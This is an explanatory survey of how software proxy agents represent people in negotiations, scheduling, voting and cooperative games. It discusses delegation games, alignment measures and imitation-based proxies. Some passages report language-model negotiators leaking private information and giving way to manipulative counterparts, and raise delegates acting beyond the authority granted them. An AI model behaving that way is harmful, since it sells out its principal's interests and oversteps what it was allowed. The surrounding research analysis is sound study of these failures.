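# Representing human preferences through proxy agents in multi-agent systems

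## People, proxy agents and shared environments

A proxy agent is software that stands in for a person in a setting where other agents also act. It may haggle over a price, look for a free hour in a calendar, cast a vote or play one side of a game. The person is called its principal, the word economists and lawyers use for anyone on whose behalf someone else acts, such as an attorney's client. Research on proxy agents draws on game theory, reinforcement learning (the training of software by numerical reward) and, more recently, tests of language models that negotiate for their users. Researchers disagree about what it takes to represent someone well.

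Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests whether language models act in their users' interests. In one of its two parts, agents schedule meetings for users with conflicting preferences. For example, Ana and Ben might both be free on Thursday at ten, two and four. Ana's agent has scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for these times, and Ben's agent has the reverse, so the better a time suits Ana, the worse it suits Ben. Microsoft assumes that each agent starts with such scores, whether the user has stated them or software has inferred them from the user's calendar history. In the other part, agents negotiate a purchase. The buyer's agent has a private reservation price, the most its user would pay, and the seller's agent has a lower one, so both sides gain from any price between the two.

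The calendar and the market are shared environments because several agents act in them and each agent's result depends on what the others do. Ana's agent can propose a meeting at ten o'clock, but she gets that time only if Ben's agent accepts.

### How to read a game

A utility function, such as Ana's slot scores, assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) relies on the standard result that adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. So the fact that Ana and Ben each have a slot scored at 0.9 is no reason to think they care equally about getting those slots.

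A reward function produces the numbers that an agent learns to accumulate during training. Researchers often treat "reward", "utility" and "payoff" as interchangeable, as Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues remarked in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). Distinguishing them is useful when an agent acts as a proxy. The utility function describes what the person prefers, but a designer writes the reward function or fits it to data, and it may misrepresent those preferences.

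A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and a utility for each player for every combination of moves. In Sourbut et al.'s running example, two self-driving cars, each with a passenger, choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a utility of 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's utility by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront.

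| | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each cell lists car 1's payoff first. If car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1 gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. The autobahn is therefore better for car 1 whatever car 2 does. The same is true for car 2, so both take the autobahn and get 3 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one car moved to the beachfront, the average payoff would rise from 3 to 4, but that car's payoff would drop from 3 to 2.

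All of these are the cars' payoffs. The passengers may weigh speed and scenery differently. Sourbut and colleagues use the term "delegation game" for a game that records both sets of payoffs.

### Three ways of designating a proxy

Nothing in the table makes car 1 anybody's representative. Someone has to designate it, and there are three quite different ways to do so.

The easiest way to represent a person in a simulation is to call one of the agents "the human" and give it a reward function. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), a paper about how a machine can learn what a person wants, does this in one of its tests. The test takes place on a simulated highway, where the reward depends on features such as speed, heading and distance from the centre of the lane. The researchers pick a weight for each feature and treat the result as the human's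 true reward function. Where they need human demonstrations, a planning algorithm generates them. Because the researchers know the true reward function exactly, they can measure how close the machine's estimate comes. But the person this agent represents is imaginary and has no preferences beyond the chosen weights, so the agent cannot misrepresent her. A good result in such a simulation is therefore weak evidence that any reward function would fit an actual person.

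A researcher can also fit a model to what people did. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the version that much later work has copied. They used a simplified form of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. For each kitchen layout, they recorded about 16 games between humans and applied behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the move a person made in each situation. A clone trained on half of the recordings served as a practice partner for the agents in training, and a clone trained on the other half, the "proxy human", was used only to test them. The clones were crude, and some got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, until a hand-written rule forced a random move. Each clone also learned from the pooled play of different people,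 so it represented a typical player rather than a particular person. Jarrett and colleagues instead trained language models to speak for individual participants in written discussions of British political questions.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated humans trained on a reward with simulated humans fitted to data, using the building game *Minecraft*, where a player had to copy a given house. Two agents were trained purely by reward for correct blocks, and others, the clones, were fitted to 18 recorded sessions with five people. After three minutes the reward-trained agents had finished 79% and 82% of the house, while real people had finished 25%. The reward-trained agents were also poor at predicting the next move of someone building alone, with error scores of 12.23 and 6.85 against 1.89 for the best clone (lower is better). But that clone's small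 errors accumulated as it built, and after twenty minutes it had finished 71% of the house, compared with 95% for people. A hybrid that planned towards the finished house while staying close to the cloned behaviour built about as well as people and predicted nearly as well as the clone. Five people is a very small sample, but the reward-trained agents had exactly the goal set for the players and still behaved very differently, so knowing a person's goal is not enough to predict what she will do.

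The remaining way doesn't need a researcher. A person instructs an agent and gives it power to act. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, call such an agent a delegate, a system "entrusted with a principal's preferences and authorized to take consequential actions". It may have very little information about her. Ana could tell her agent only "mornings if possible". It is still her agent because she has given it authority to act. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain, therefore borrows its terms from the law of agency. Under those terms, the agent should take binding steps only within its authority and ask before going further.

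### Stand-ins and delegates

Agents that a researcher has labelled or fitted mostly serve as stand-ins for training or testing other agents, and their moves don't commit anyone to anything. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) explains that they are used because recruiting real users for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Language models now play the customer in widely used tests of service agents. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that they have also begun to play this role in reinforcement learning, where their replies shape what the other agent learns.

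Tests with a proxy agent sometimes lead to the same conclusion as tests with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested their new training method in *Overcooked* with a model cloned from human play and with 73 real participants. The method outperformed its rivals in both cases.

Simulated users have been less convincing in customer-service tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people measured against other people scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the service agent made a mistake, which raised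 the agent's success rate above what it achieved with humans. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and that the simulated users were least like speakers of African American and Indian English. *UserProxyBench* gives an example of how an agent's score can hide a simulator's fault. In a task meant to check whether the agent asks for a phone number, the simulated customer gives the number unprompted, and the agent gets the same score as if it had asked.

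Faults like these in a stand-in can spoil a measurement, as when an over-agreeable stand-in makes a test too easy, or send training in the wrong direction, but they don't commit anyone to a purchase. When the agent is a delegate, the principal bears the loss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, observes that when a firm authorises an agent to negotiate, the agent's offers, concessions and acceptances settle the terms of the contract. If that agent is over-agreeable, the firm pays too much.

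The same software may serve as a stand-in or a delegate. Jarrett and colleagues suggest using their models as stand-ins, for scenario studies and for improving a decision procedure before real groups use it. If one of those models is connected to a live vote with the permission of the person it represents, it becomes a delegate.

### Why other agents make representation harder

Helping a single user is already difficult. The usual formal model is the assistance game, which Laidlaw and colleagues define as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function that only the human can see at first. Their *Minecraft* version has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the same set-up. The shared reward makes the problem easier, because whatever the human reveals about her goal helps both players.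 As long as her way of playing stays fixed, the assistant can also treat her as part of the environment, so the game becomes a single-agent decision problem with incomplete information.

Ben's agent takes away both comforts. It has a different objective, and it can change its play in response to what Ana's agent does.

An agent that depends on another player can do badly even when both share a goal. Carroll and colleagues show this with two toy games. In the competitive game, an AI system picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it aims for the outcome worth 8 to both players, assuming the human will too, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game. The same problem appeared in their kitchen experiments, where agents that had trained only with other AI agents scored very well together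 but far worse with the proxy human. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Agents that train together can also settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game *Hanabi* that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. So a proxy can have the right objective and still serve its principal badly because it was trained with partners unlike the ones it meets.

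Scheduling decisions can also limit later options, even when agents have no conflict of interest. *CalBench* (2026) tests cooperative calendar agents that each hold a private calendar. The agents receive meetings one at a time and must fit them into days already partly filled by earlier commitments. If they fill a free hour now, they may lose the only time that suits three people for a later meeting.

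Where interests do conflict, the other side can also use what it learns about the proxy. Once Ben's agent finds out that Ana would accept two o'clock, it has little reason to offer ten. The openness that helps an assistant serve its own user can hurt that user in a negotiation. Hua and colleagues report that leading language models disclosed private information without being asked and abandoned contested positions after slight resistance, which they attribute to training that rewards agreeable, cooperative conversation. As some evidence for this, they trained a small model, of 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling. Before training, 3% of its opening bids as a buyer were below its target price; afterwards 78% were. A combined version averaged 0.627 on their utility scale, against 0.613 for GPT-5.2, a far larger general-purpose model. The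 small model had the advantage of practising these kinds of game, but the result does suggest that the large models' weaknesses were not due to insufficient size.

Microsoft's calendar test supports this. The agents nearly always booked the meeting, but on average at times closer to the other side's preferences than to their user's. Against counterparts designed to manipulate them, three of the four models did substantially worse. The agents did even worse when negotiating prices. Microsoft gave the two sides exactly opposed preferences, a sharper conflict than most scheduling involves, so the size of the losses may not carry over to ordinary meetings. But an agent can lose out even without manipulation, because a counterpart that can predict the minimum the agent will accept need only offer that minimum.

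A predictable proxy can also benefit its principal, because other agents adjust to a stubborn proxy just as they do to a soft one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds on a proposal that takes this further by having people's delegates play with altered payoffs, chosen so that every player ends up at least as well off as before.

### Four views of a good representative

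Suppose Ben's agent has offered four o'clock and shows no sign of changing its offer. What Ana's agent should do next depends on which of four views one takes.

- A proxy should behave as its principal would, so if Ana would sigh and accept four o'clock, her agent should accept it too.
- A proxy should pursue what its principal prefers, so the agent should go on working for ten o'clock however quickly Ana herself would have given way.
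- A proxy should have whatever objective leaves its principal best off once the others have responded to it, and that may be one she does not share, such as a flat refusal to meet after noon.
- A proxy must have its principal's authority and answer to her for its use, so even a ten o'clock meeting is no success if Ana never allowed the agent to book one.

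## The view that a proxy should behave as the person would

Having a proxy behave as Ana would is attractive mainly because anyone with her records can check it. An evaluator can give the proxy the invitations Ana answered last year and count the mismatches. Ana doesn't have to supply a score for every hour of the week, which she may never have worked out, and the designer doesn't have to guess her scores. Copying also picks up habits that a list of goals would leave out. In the *Minecraft* experiment described earlier, agents that shared the players' goal predicted their moves far worse than clones did.

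The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) proposes a demanding version of the check, the "Volitional Turing Test". A proxy passes if the person it represents cannot tell its decisions from the ones she would have made herself. CIP wants such proxies because a small misreading of someone's instructions can grow as many agents act on one another's output, and feedback from the user afterwards comes too late. But its planned evaluations are coarser than the test, because they measure how well language models predict the poll answers of demographic groups, and a model can be right about a group while being wrong about most of its members.

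### Representation by equivalent outcomes

Jarrett and colleagues formalize this view. In their model, each participant in a collective decision has a type, which describes her preferences among the possible outcomes, and a behaviour, which gives the probability of everything she might do or say in each situation. A decision mechanism takes what everyone does or says and produces the next situation. The outcome is the situation reached after a fixed number of rounds, which is one for a vote and many for a negotiation.

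The obvious standard for a proxy is a clone, which has the same probabilities as the person in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues think that this asks both too much and too little. It asks too much because parts of a person's conduct, such as her turns of phrase, may have no effect on the result. It asks too little because a model that is almost right at each step can go badly wrong over several, as early errors change the situations it meets later. (A perfect clone has no errors to build up, so this complaint applies only to approximate clones, the only kind anyone can make.)

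They therefore judge a proxy by what happens when it takes the person's place in the mechanism. The proxy is equivalent to the person if the participants' expected payoffs stay the same. They prove that every exact clone passes this test, and that proxies that are not clones also pass where some part of people's conduct never affects the payoffs.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third colleague, Cleo, vote by majority on whether to meet at ten or at four. The ballot has a space for comments, which the counting software ignores. Ana always votes for ten and adds a paragraph about the school run. Her proxy votes for ten and leaves the space blank. The proxy isn't a clone of Ana, but however Ben and Cleo vote, the result is the same as if she had voted herself.

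The definition can also let in a much stranger proxy. If Ben and Cleo always vote for ten, a proxy that votes for four on Ana's behalf changes the count from 3–0 to 2–1, and ten still wins. Judged on this vote alone, a proxy that votes against Ana's wishes represents her perfectly. The measure that Jarrett and colleagues propose has a safeguard against this. It takes the largest discrepancy in expected payoffs over a whole class of mechanisms and payoff functions. Suppose the class also includes a rule that draws one ballot at random and follows it. With Ana's earlier scores of 0.9 for ten o'clock and 0.1 for four, her expected payoffs are:

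| Voting rule | Ana votes for ten | Her proxy votes for four |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One ballot drawn at random | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The random draw exposes the proxy because Ana's ballot has a one-in-three chance of deciding the outcome. The safeguard therefore depends on the class of mechanisms used to test the proxy. An evaluator who tests only one rule, with fellow voters who happen to agree with Ana, may approve a proxy that fails her the first time her vote affects the outcome.

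The definition compares the payoff the proxy gets for Ana with the payoff she would have got herself, not with the best the proxy could get. A proxy that won her a better time than she would have won is no more equivalent to her than one that did worse by the same amount.

### The consensus study

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on written discussions among groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million, without seeing the others' opinions. A language model with 70 billion parameters, acting as mediator, turned the opinions into a draft consensus statement. Each person then critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The proxies replaced people only in writing the critiques.

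The data came from 1,662 of these discussions, with 2,290 participants. The researchers used 1,828 people for training and the other 462 for testing, and no person or question appeared in both sets. The models therefore had to predict the reactions of people who weren't in the training data, using a prompt that contained the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft, and what that person had written in other discussions.

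The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, by training them further to give high probability to the critiques people had written. They compared these with the same models before fine-tuning, and used each person's own critique as the upper limit on performance. A much larger language model judged the texts, and another model predicted how much each participant would agree with the final statement.

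One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Without fine-tuning, the larger model generated a response that expressed doubt that there should be a tax at all. After fine-tuning, its response supported the tax and warned against making it so severe that people left. The smaller fine-tuned model's response only expressed agreement and said that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue".

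Fine-tuning and size both helped across the test set. Predicted agreement with the final statement fell significantly when models without fine-tuning replaced one or all of the participants, but fell little or not at all with the fine-tuned models. However, when the judge compared final statements after a single participant was replaced, even the weakest model came within 13% of the ceiling. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying critiques. As with the contrary voter, a bad proxy does no visible damage if the mechanism overrides it. Replacing the whole group gives a more informative comparison. The gap widened to 30%, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the rest.

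In the same study, models given only a person's demographic details did much worse than models given that person's earlier opinions and critiques, and adding the demographic details to those writings made almost no difference. This is a reason to build proxies from an individual's own record.

The results are limited evidence that a proxy can stand in for someone. No participant read what her proxy wrote or the resulting statement, so the payoffs are one model's estimate of human approval. The experiment tested only one mechanism, although the definition calls for a class of them. The prompt included the person's opinion on the question, so the proxy had to predict only her reaction to a draft, which is easier than predicting her view. The work first appeared at a workshop in 2023, and its models are small by current standards, so newer ones may well do better. Jarrett and colleagues do not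 recommend their proxies as substitutes for human accountability.

### How much to tell a proxy

The participants in that study had already done the writing. Someone who sets up a proxy of her own has to decide how much to tell it, and Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat this decision as a game. Two people are planning a weekend together, and each has a position on a scale from introverted to extroverted activities. Each proxy starts from a prior, its picture of what people in general want, and moves towards its principal's position as she reveals more:

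proxy's expected position = λ × principal's position + (1 − λ) × prior

The weight λ rises from 0, when she reveals nothing, to 1, when she reveals everything, and each additional disclosure raises it by less. The joint decision is the average of the two proxies' positions. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that decision and her own position, plus a penalty for revealing information. The penalty grows at an increasing rate and is infinite if she reveals everything.

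Chen and colleagues prove that if both people are close enough to the prior, neither reveals anything, and both proxies express the average taste. Nobody ever reveals everything, which follows almost directly from the infinite cost of doing so. They also show, more surprisingly, that people on opposite sides of the prior reveal more than people equally far from it on the same side.

In an example worked out with the functions from the simulations, the prior is 0 and Ana wants 3. If Ben also wants 3, each of them reveals two-thirds of the possible information, because each relies partly on the other's effort. Both proxies report 2, so the decision is 2, although both people want 3. If Ben wants −3 instead, each reveals eight-ninths to offset the other's pull. The conflict makes both proxies more accurate, but the extra disclosure cancels out. The decision is 0, halfway between Ana and Ben,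 as it would have been if neither had revealed anything.

Chen and colleagues also compare proxies with taking part in person, assuming that people express their preferences fully in person. The pair's combined distance from what they want is never smaller with proxies, but proxies can still be worth using when attending takes enough time and effort. One person can even gain when the other's proxy understates the other's view. If Ana is at 3 and Ben is exactly at the prior, Ben reveals nothing and Ana reveals about 81%, so the decision is about 1.2 instead of the 1.5 they would have reached in person, which leaves Ben better off.

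These theorems assume a particular learning rule, two people, one dimension of taste, and that people can't lie to their own proxies. Ana would have a reason to lie, since claiming to be at 5 would move the average closer to her real preference. Chen and colleagues ran no trials with real language models. But if real proxies fall back on a general prior, their faithfulness depends on the principal's effort as well as on the software, and people with unusual preferences have to make the most effort.

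### The human proxy in *Overcooked*

Researchers have the longest experience of replacing a person with copied behaviour in the game *Overcooked*. Unlike a critique, which is a single paragraph, or a position on a scale, which is a single number, a cook's behaviour in the game consists of hundreds of moves, and the right move often depends on what the other cook is doing.

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play, which trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself. Self-play had produced champions at competitive games such as Go. The agents that did badly with the proxy human had been trained this way, apparently because they had adapted to their copies' habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and would stand waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they played as if everyone would walk round in the same direction,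 and they kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until that player gave up. Their copies had always used the same pot and walked the same way, so the agents had never needed to do anything else.

The remedy was to train an agent with a clone of human players as its partner. This agent scored much better with the proxy human, a separate clone, than the self-play agents did. With 60 real people, it beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues guess that the advantage was smaller with real people because people learned to work around a stubborn partner, which a clone cannot do. Clones that took the agent's place tended to score between the self-play agents and the agent trained with a clone, so copied human behaviour was more useful for training an agent than for playing in its place.

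The human clone may have helped because its clumsiness led the agent into a wider range of situations, rather than because it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later work lent it support. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent with all these versions, including the incompetent ones, as partners. When paired with a human proxy, the new agent outscored one trained with a human clone, even though it had never practised with anything like a human. It also did better with real people in a study of 114 participants, who preferred it. When the less skilled partners were left out of training, the average number of soups delivered with the proxy fell from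 10.6 to 4.7. The comparison put cloning at a slight disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen to divide between two clones. Still, it showed that an agent can learn to work with people without training on copies of them.

Partners made this way differ in skill and habits, but they all learned from the game's score, and a person may care about something else. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen that accepts both onion soup and tomato soup, with the tomatoes further away. Every practice partner trained on the score settled on onions. An agent trained with those partners worked badly with anyone who preferred tomatoes, because it kept adding onions to the pot and the mixed soup was worth nothing. Yu and colleagues instead gave the practice partners hidden rewards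 with random weights on various events in the game, so that some partners favoured tomatoes. The resulting agent did better with human clones, scripted partners and real people.

Other researchers questioned whether one clone could represent people in general. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people playing *Overcooked* follow several different conventions, some of which a self-play agent never learns. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tested a model that generates many different partners, trained on simulated players and then adjusted with a small amount of human data. Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and their method still worked in 100 new kitchens where methods that had trained in one kitchen at a time failed. They used a human clone, made from the 2019 recordings, only for testing, whereas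 Carroll and colleagues had also trained an agent with one.

### Copied mistakes

A proxy that behaves as a person would also copies her mistakes, and she bears the consequences. Jarrett and colleagues warn that their models carry over the biases of the people they imitate. If Ana tends to accept the first time slot she is offered, even when a better one is free, a faithful proxy will do the same. It will pass every test of whether it behaves as she would, but she will miss the better slot.

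A defender of copying can point to the tomato example. Judged by the game's score, a cook who walks past the onions is making a mistake, but an agent that ignored this "mistake" ruined the soup. A record of what someone did doesn't show which choices they would want corrected. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it optimal. This is easy to prove, since a reward of zero for everything makes all play equally good, but it shows how little a record can establish by itself. Anyone who wants to remove Ana's mistakes needs other information about what she wants, while copying her doesn't require deciding which of her choices are mistakes.

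A proxy that behaves as the person would serves her tastes well, but it also repeats her mistakes. If Ana double-books herself twice a year, she would rather her proxy didn't, and asking her would confirm it. If the proxy leaves out whatever she would disown, however, it is no longer copying her behaviour, and its designer again has to find out what she wants.

Human mistakes are worth keeping in a proxy used for training or testing. The self-play agents failed largely because they had never trained with a partner who did anything unexpected, and testing them with a partner that made no human errors would have hidden the problem.

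### Situations the person never met

A clone has to extrapolate in any situation missing from its recordings, and its own small errors can lead it into one. The cooks that got stuck in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens are an example. Carroll and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning will exploit such faults in a model of a human. In a negotiation, a seller's agent that trains against a copy of Ana might similarly find an odd sequence of offers that the copy would accept but Ana never would.

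Even an accurate copy can go out of date, because other agents respond to it. If Ben's agent took the good slot three weeks running, Ana would probably become firmer, but a copy made from her earlier correspondence might keep giving way. In Carroll and colleagues' study, people adapted to their partners during a game, while the clones did not.

The usual answer is to collect more data. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people again with the current version of the agent and retraining the clone on the new games. They also propose models with memory for players who learn. For a personal proxy, this means going back to Ana repeatedly, which imposes the kind of burden that keeps people from full disclosure in Chen and colleagues' model. Language models may reduce how much data she has to supply. Jarrett and colleagues' proxies handled people and questions that were absent from training,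 though the prompt included the person's opinion on each question. If a choice is really new to Ana, there may be nothing to copy yet, and researchers dispute whether people have settled preferences before they face such a choice.

In those cases the proxy could hand the decision back to her. CIP says a representative agent must be able to do this and to look actively for gaps in its understanding of the person. Recognising when to hand a decision back is difficult. A stuck cook is easy to detect because it stands still. The small model that praised the wealth-tax draft for its nuances had missed the participant's main worry, but its reply showed no sign of this.

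## The view that a proxy should pursue what the person prefers

Supporters of this view think a proxy should share the person's ends but may use better means, just as a client hires a lawyer to argue her case better than she could herself. For example, if Ana would take the first slot offered, her proxy could hold out for one she scores higher.

Sharing the person's goals also helps a proxy in situations her records don't cover, because if it knows how she ranks the outcomes, it can work out a reply to a new kind of offer.

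The drawback is that someone has to learn her utility function, which is harder than collecting her old emails. Even with the right utility function, the proxy has to deal with other people's proxies, and Sourbut and colleagues' work on delegation games shows how much can go wrong when proxies interact.

### Two cars and their passengers

In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Sourbut and colleagues call the game with the agents' payoffs the "agent game", and the game with the same moves but the principals' payoffs the "principal game".

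In their example of the two self-driving cars, the passengers' payoffs differ from the cars':

| Roads taken | Cars 1 and 2 | Cars' average | Passengers 1 and 2 | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Car 1 autobahn, car 2 beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Car 1 beachfront, car 2 autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Both beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

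When each car chooses its own route, both take the autobahn and average 3. They could average 4 by splitting up, so this is a failure of cooperation. No combination of moves achieves the ideal average of 6, because each car would need the autobahn to itself.

There is also a failure of control, because passenger 1 would rather take the beachfront. Suppose an engineer gives car 1 its passenger's payoffs and leaves car 2 unchanged. Car 2 still takes the autobahn. Car 1 now gets 4 on the beachfront and 2 on the autobahn, so it takes the beachfront. Passenger 1's payoff rises from 2 to 4, and passenger 2's from 3 to 6. Correcting one proxy helps both passengers here only because they like the same outcome best.

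### Measuring alignment and capability

An agent can fail its principal because it has the wrong preferences or because it pursues the right ones badly. A group of agents can fail because their preferences conflict or because they work together poorly. Sourbut and colleagues define a measure for each of these four causes.

Individual alignment compares an agent's utility function with its principal's. Since different numbers can describe the same preferences, one first normalises both functions, by subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of size. In the car example, the central value is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs, which is 3 for everyone. The size is the largest remaining number, which is 3 for both cars and passenger 2, but only 1 for passenger 1. For car 1 and its passenger this gives:

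| Roads taken | Car 1 | Passenger 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both autobahn | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Car 1 autobahn, car 2 beachfront | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car 1 beachfront, car 2 autobahn | −1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Both beachfront | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The distance between the two functions is the largest gap, 4/3, and the formula is:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × distance

Car 1 therefore scores 1/3. Car 2 and its passenger differ at only one outcome, by 1/3, so car 2 scores 5/6. Scores range from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical preferences.

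Sourbut and colleagues use the largest gap here to keep the arithmetic simple, but this measure can give a score of 0 to preferences that are not exact opposites. In their experiments, they subtract the mean and use ordinary straight-line distance, so the score depends on the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. Unrelated preferences then score about 0.29 rather than 0.5, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

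The measure counts disagreements over every outcome, including outcomes the agents never reach. Counting only the likely outcomes would mix up an agent's preferences with its skill, because what is likely depends on how well the agents play. In the example, the largest gap concerns the outcome that passenger 1 likes best, which the cars never reach because car 1 has the wrong preferences.

Individual capability measures where an agent's payoff falls between the worst and best it could get, given what the others do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If car 2 is on the autobahn, car 1 gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront, so it scores 1 and 0 respectively. The measure uses the agent's own payoffs, so car 1 can score 1 while taking a road its passenger doesn't want.

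To calculate collective alignment, one compares each agent's normalised utility function with a function that represents the group's average. One then averages the distances, giving more weight to agents with more at stake, and subtracts the result from 1. The cars score 1/3 and the passengers 5/8, so the passengers in this example conflict less than their cars do.

Collective capability measures how far the agents get from their worst Nash equilibrium towards the best average they could achieve. If neither car makes mistakes of its own, an average of 3 scores 0, an average of 4 scores 1, and an average of 3.5 scores one half. The measure covers every way of cooperating, whether by promises, communication or institutions, so one can't tell from a high score how the agents cooperated.

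A perfect score also doesn't determine how well the passengers do. The cars average 4 whichever one takes the beachfront, but the passengers average 5 if car 1 takes it and 3 if car 2 does.

### Good proxies and bad outcomes

Suppose that Ana's and Ben's agents have exactly their principals' preferences and never make a mistake. Each can share its principal's calendar or block off most of the free hours to force the other to fit in:

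| | Ben's agent shares | Ben's agent blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent shares** | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 1 |
| **Ana's agent blocks** | 1, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

If Ben's agent shares, Ana's agent gets 1 by blocking and 0.95 by sharing. If Ben's agent blocks, Ana's gets 0.05 by blocking and nothing by sharing. Ana's agent therefore blocks, Ben's does the same, and Ana and Ben get 0.05 each when they could have had 0.95. Sourbut and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma like this one to prove, in their Lemma 2, that even with perfect individual alignment and capability, the principals can lose almost the whole range between the worst and the ideal result. Ana and Ben lose 0.9 of that range, and the loss approaches the whole range as the 0.95 payoff approaches 1 and the 0.05 payoff approaches 0.

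The lemma limits what faithful representation can do, but it isn't evidence that copying would be better, because Ana and Ben would reach the same outcome if they reasoned as their agents do. To avoid that outcome, the agents need a way to make a binding agreement, or objectives that differ from their principals', such as a reward with a social term that gives weight to the other person's result.

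Even very similar interests may not be enough to prevent a bad outcome. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays both the lower claim, with a small bonus for whoever made it and a small penalty for the other. Their payoffs are nearly the same in every outcome, yet each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest possible claim. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to show that collective alignment can approach 1 while the loss approaches the maximum.

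Even if the agents cooperated perfectly, the outcome could be unfair. Suppose Ana's agent uses her exact scores multiplied by ten, while Ben's agent uses his unchanged. Both agents represent their person's preferences correctly, but if they choose whatever gives them the highest total score, Ana gets her way almost every time. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning neither person can do better without the other doing worse, but it may not give Ana and Ben the highest average benefit. For that, the agents' scores must also be in proportion to what each person has at stake, so someone has to compare how much Ana and Ben care.

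### How much the principals can lose

Sourbut and colleagues combine the measures in an upper limit on the principals' loss, the difference between the best average they could have and the one they get. In outline:

loss ≤ misalignment + r × (agents' mistakes + failed cooperation) + R

- Misalignment is 4K/n times the sum, over all principals, of each one's stake × (1 − individual alignment). Here n is the number of principals, the stake is the size used in normalising, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance.
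- The agents' mistakes count by how far they could lower the agents' worst equilibrium average.
- Failed cooperation is (1 − collective capability) times the gap between the agents' worst equilibrium average and their best achievable one.
- The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals', and R allows for conversion rates that differ between pairs.

For the two cars on the autobahn, K is 1 and misalignment comes to 2 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6), or about 2.33. The other terms add 1.33, so the limit on the passengers' loss is 3.67. They actually lose 2.5, and they could never lose more than 3.5, because their average can't fall below 1.5 whatever the cars do. The limit therefore adds nothing to what the table shows. The formula is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for predicting the loss.

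The gap between the ideal average and the best achievable one is also limited to at most K × the average stake × (1 − collective alignment). For the cars, this limit is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the difference between 6 and 4.

The researchers also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth from 0 to 1, generating 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the limits became looser. The simulations involved no people. The agents could not randomise their moves, because no known method finds all the randomised near-equilibria of large games.

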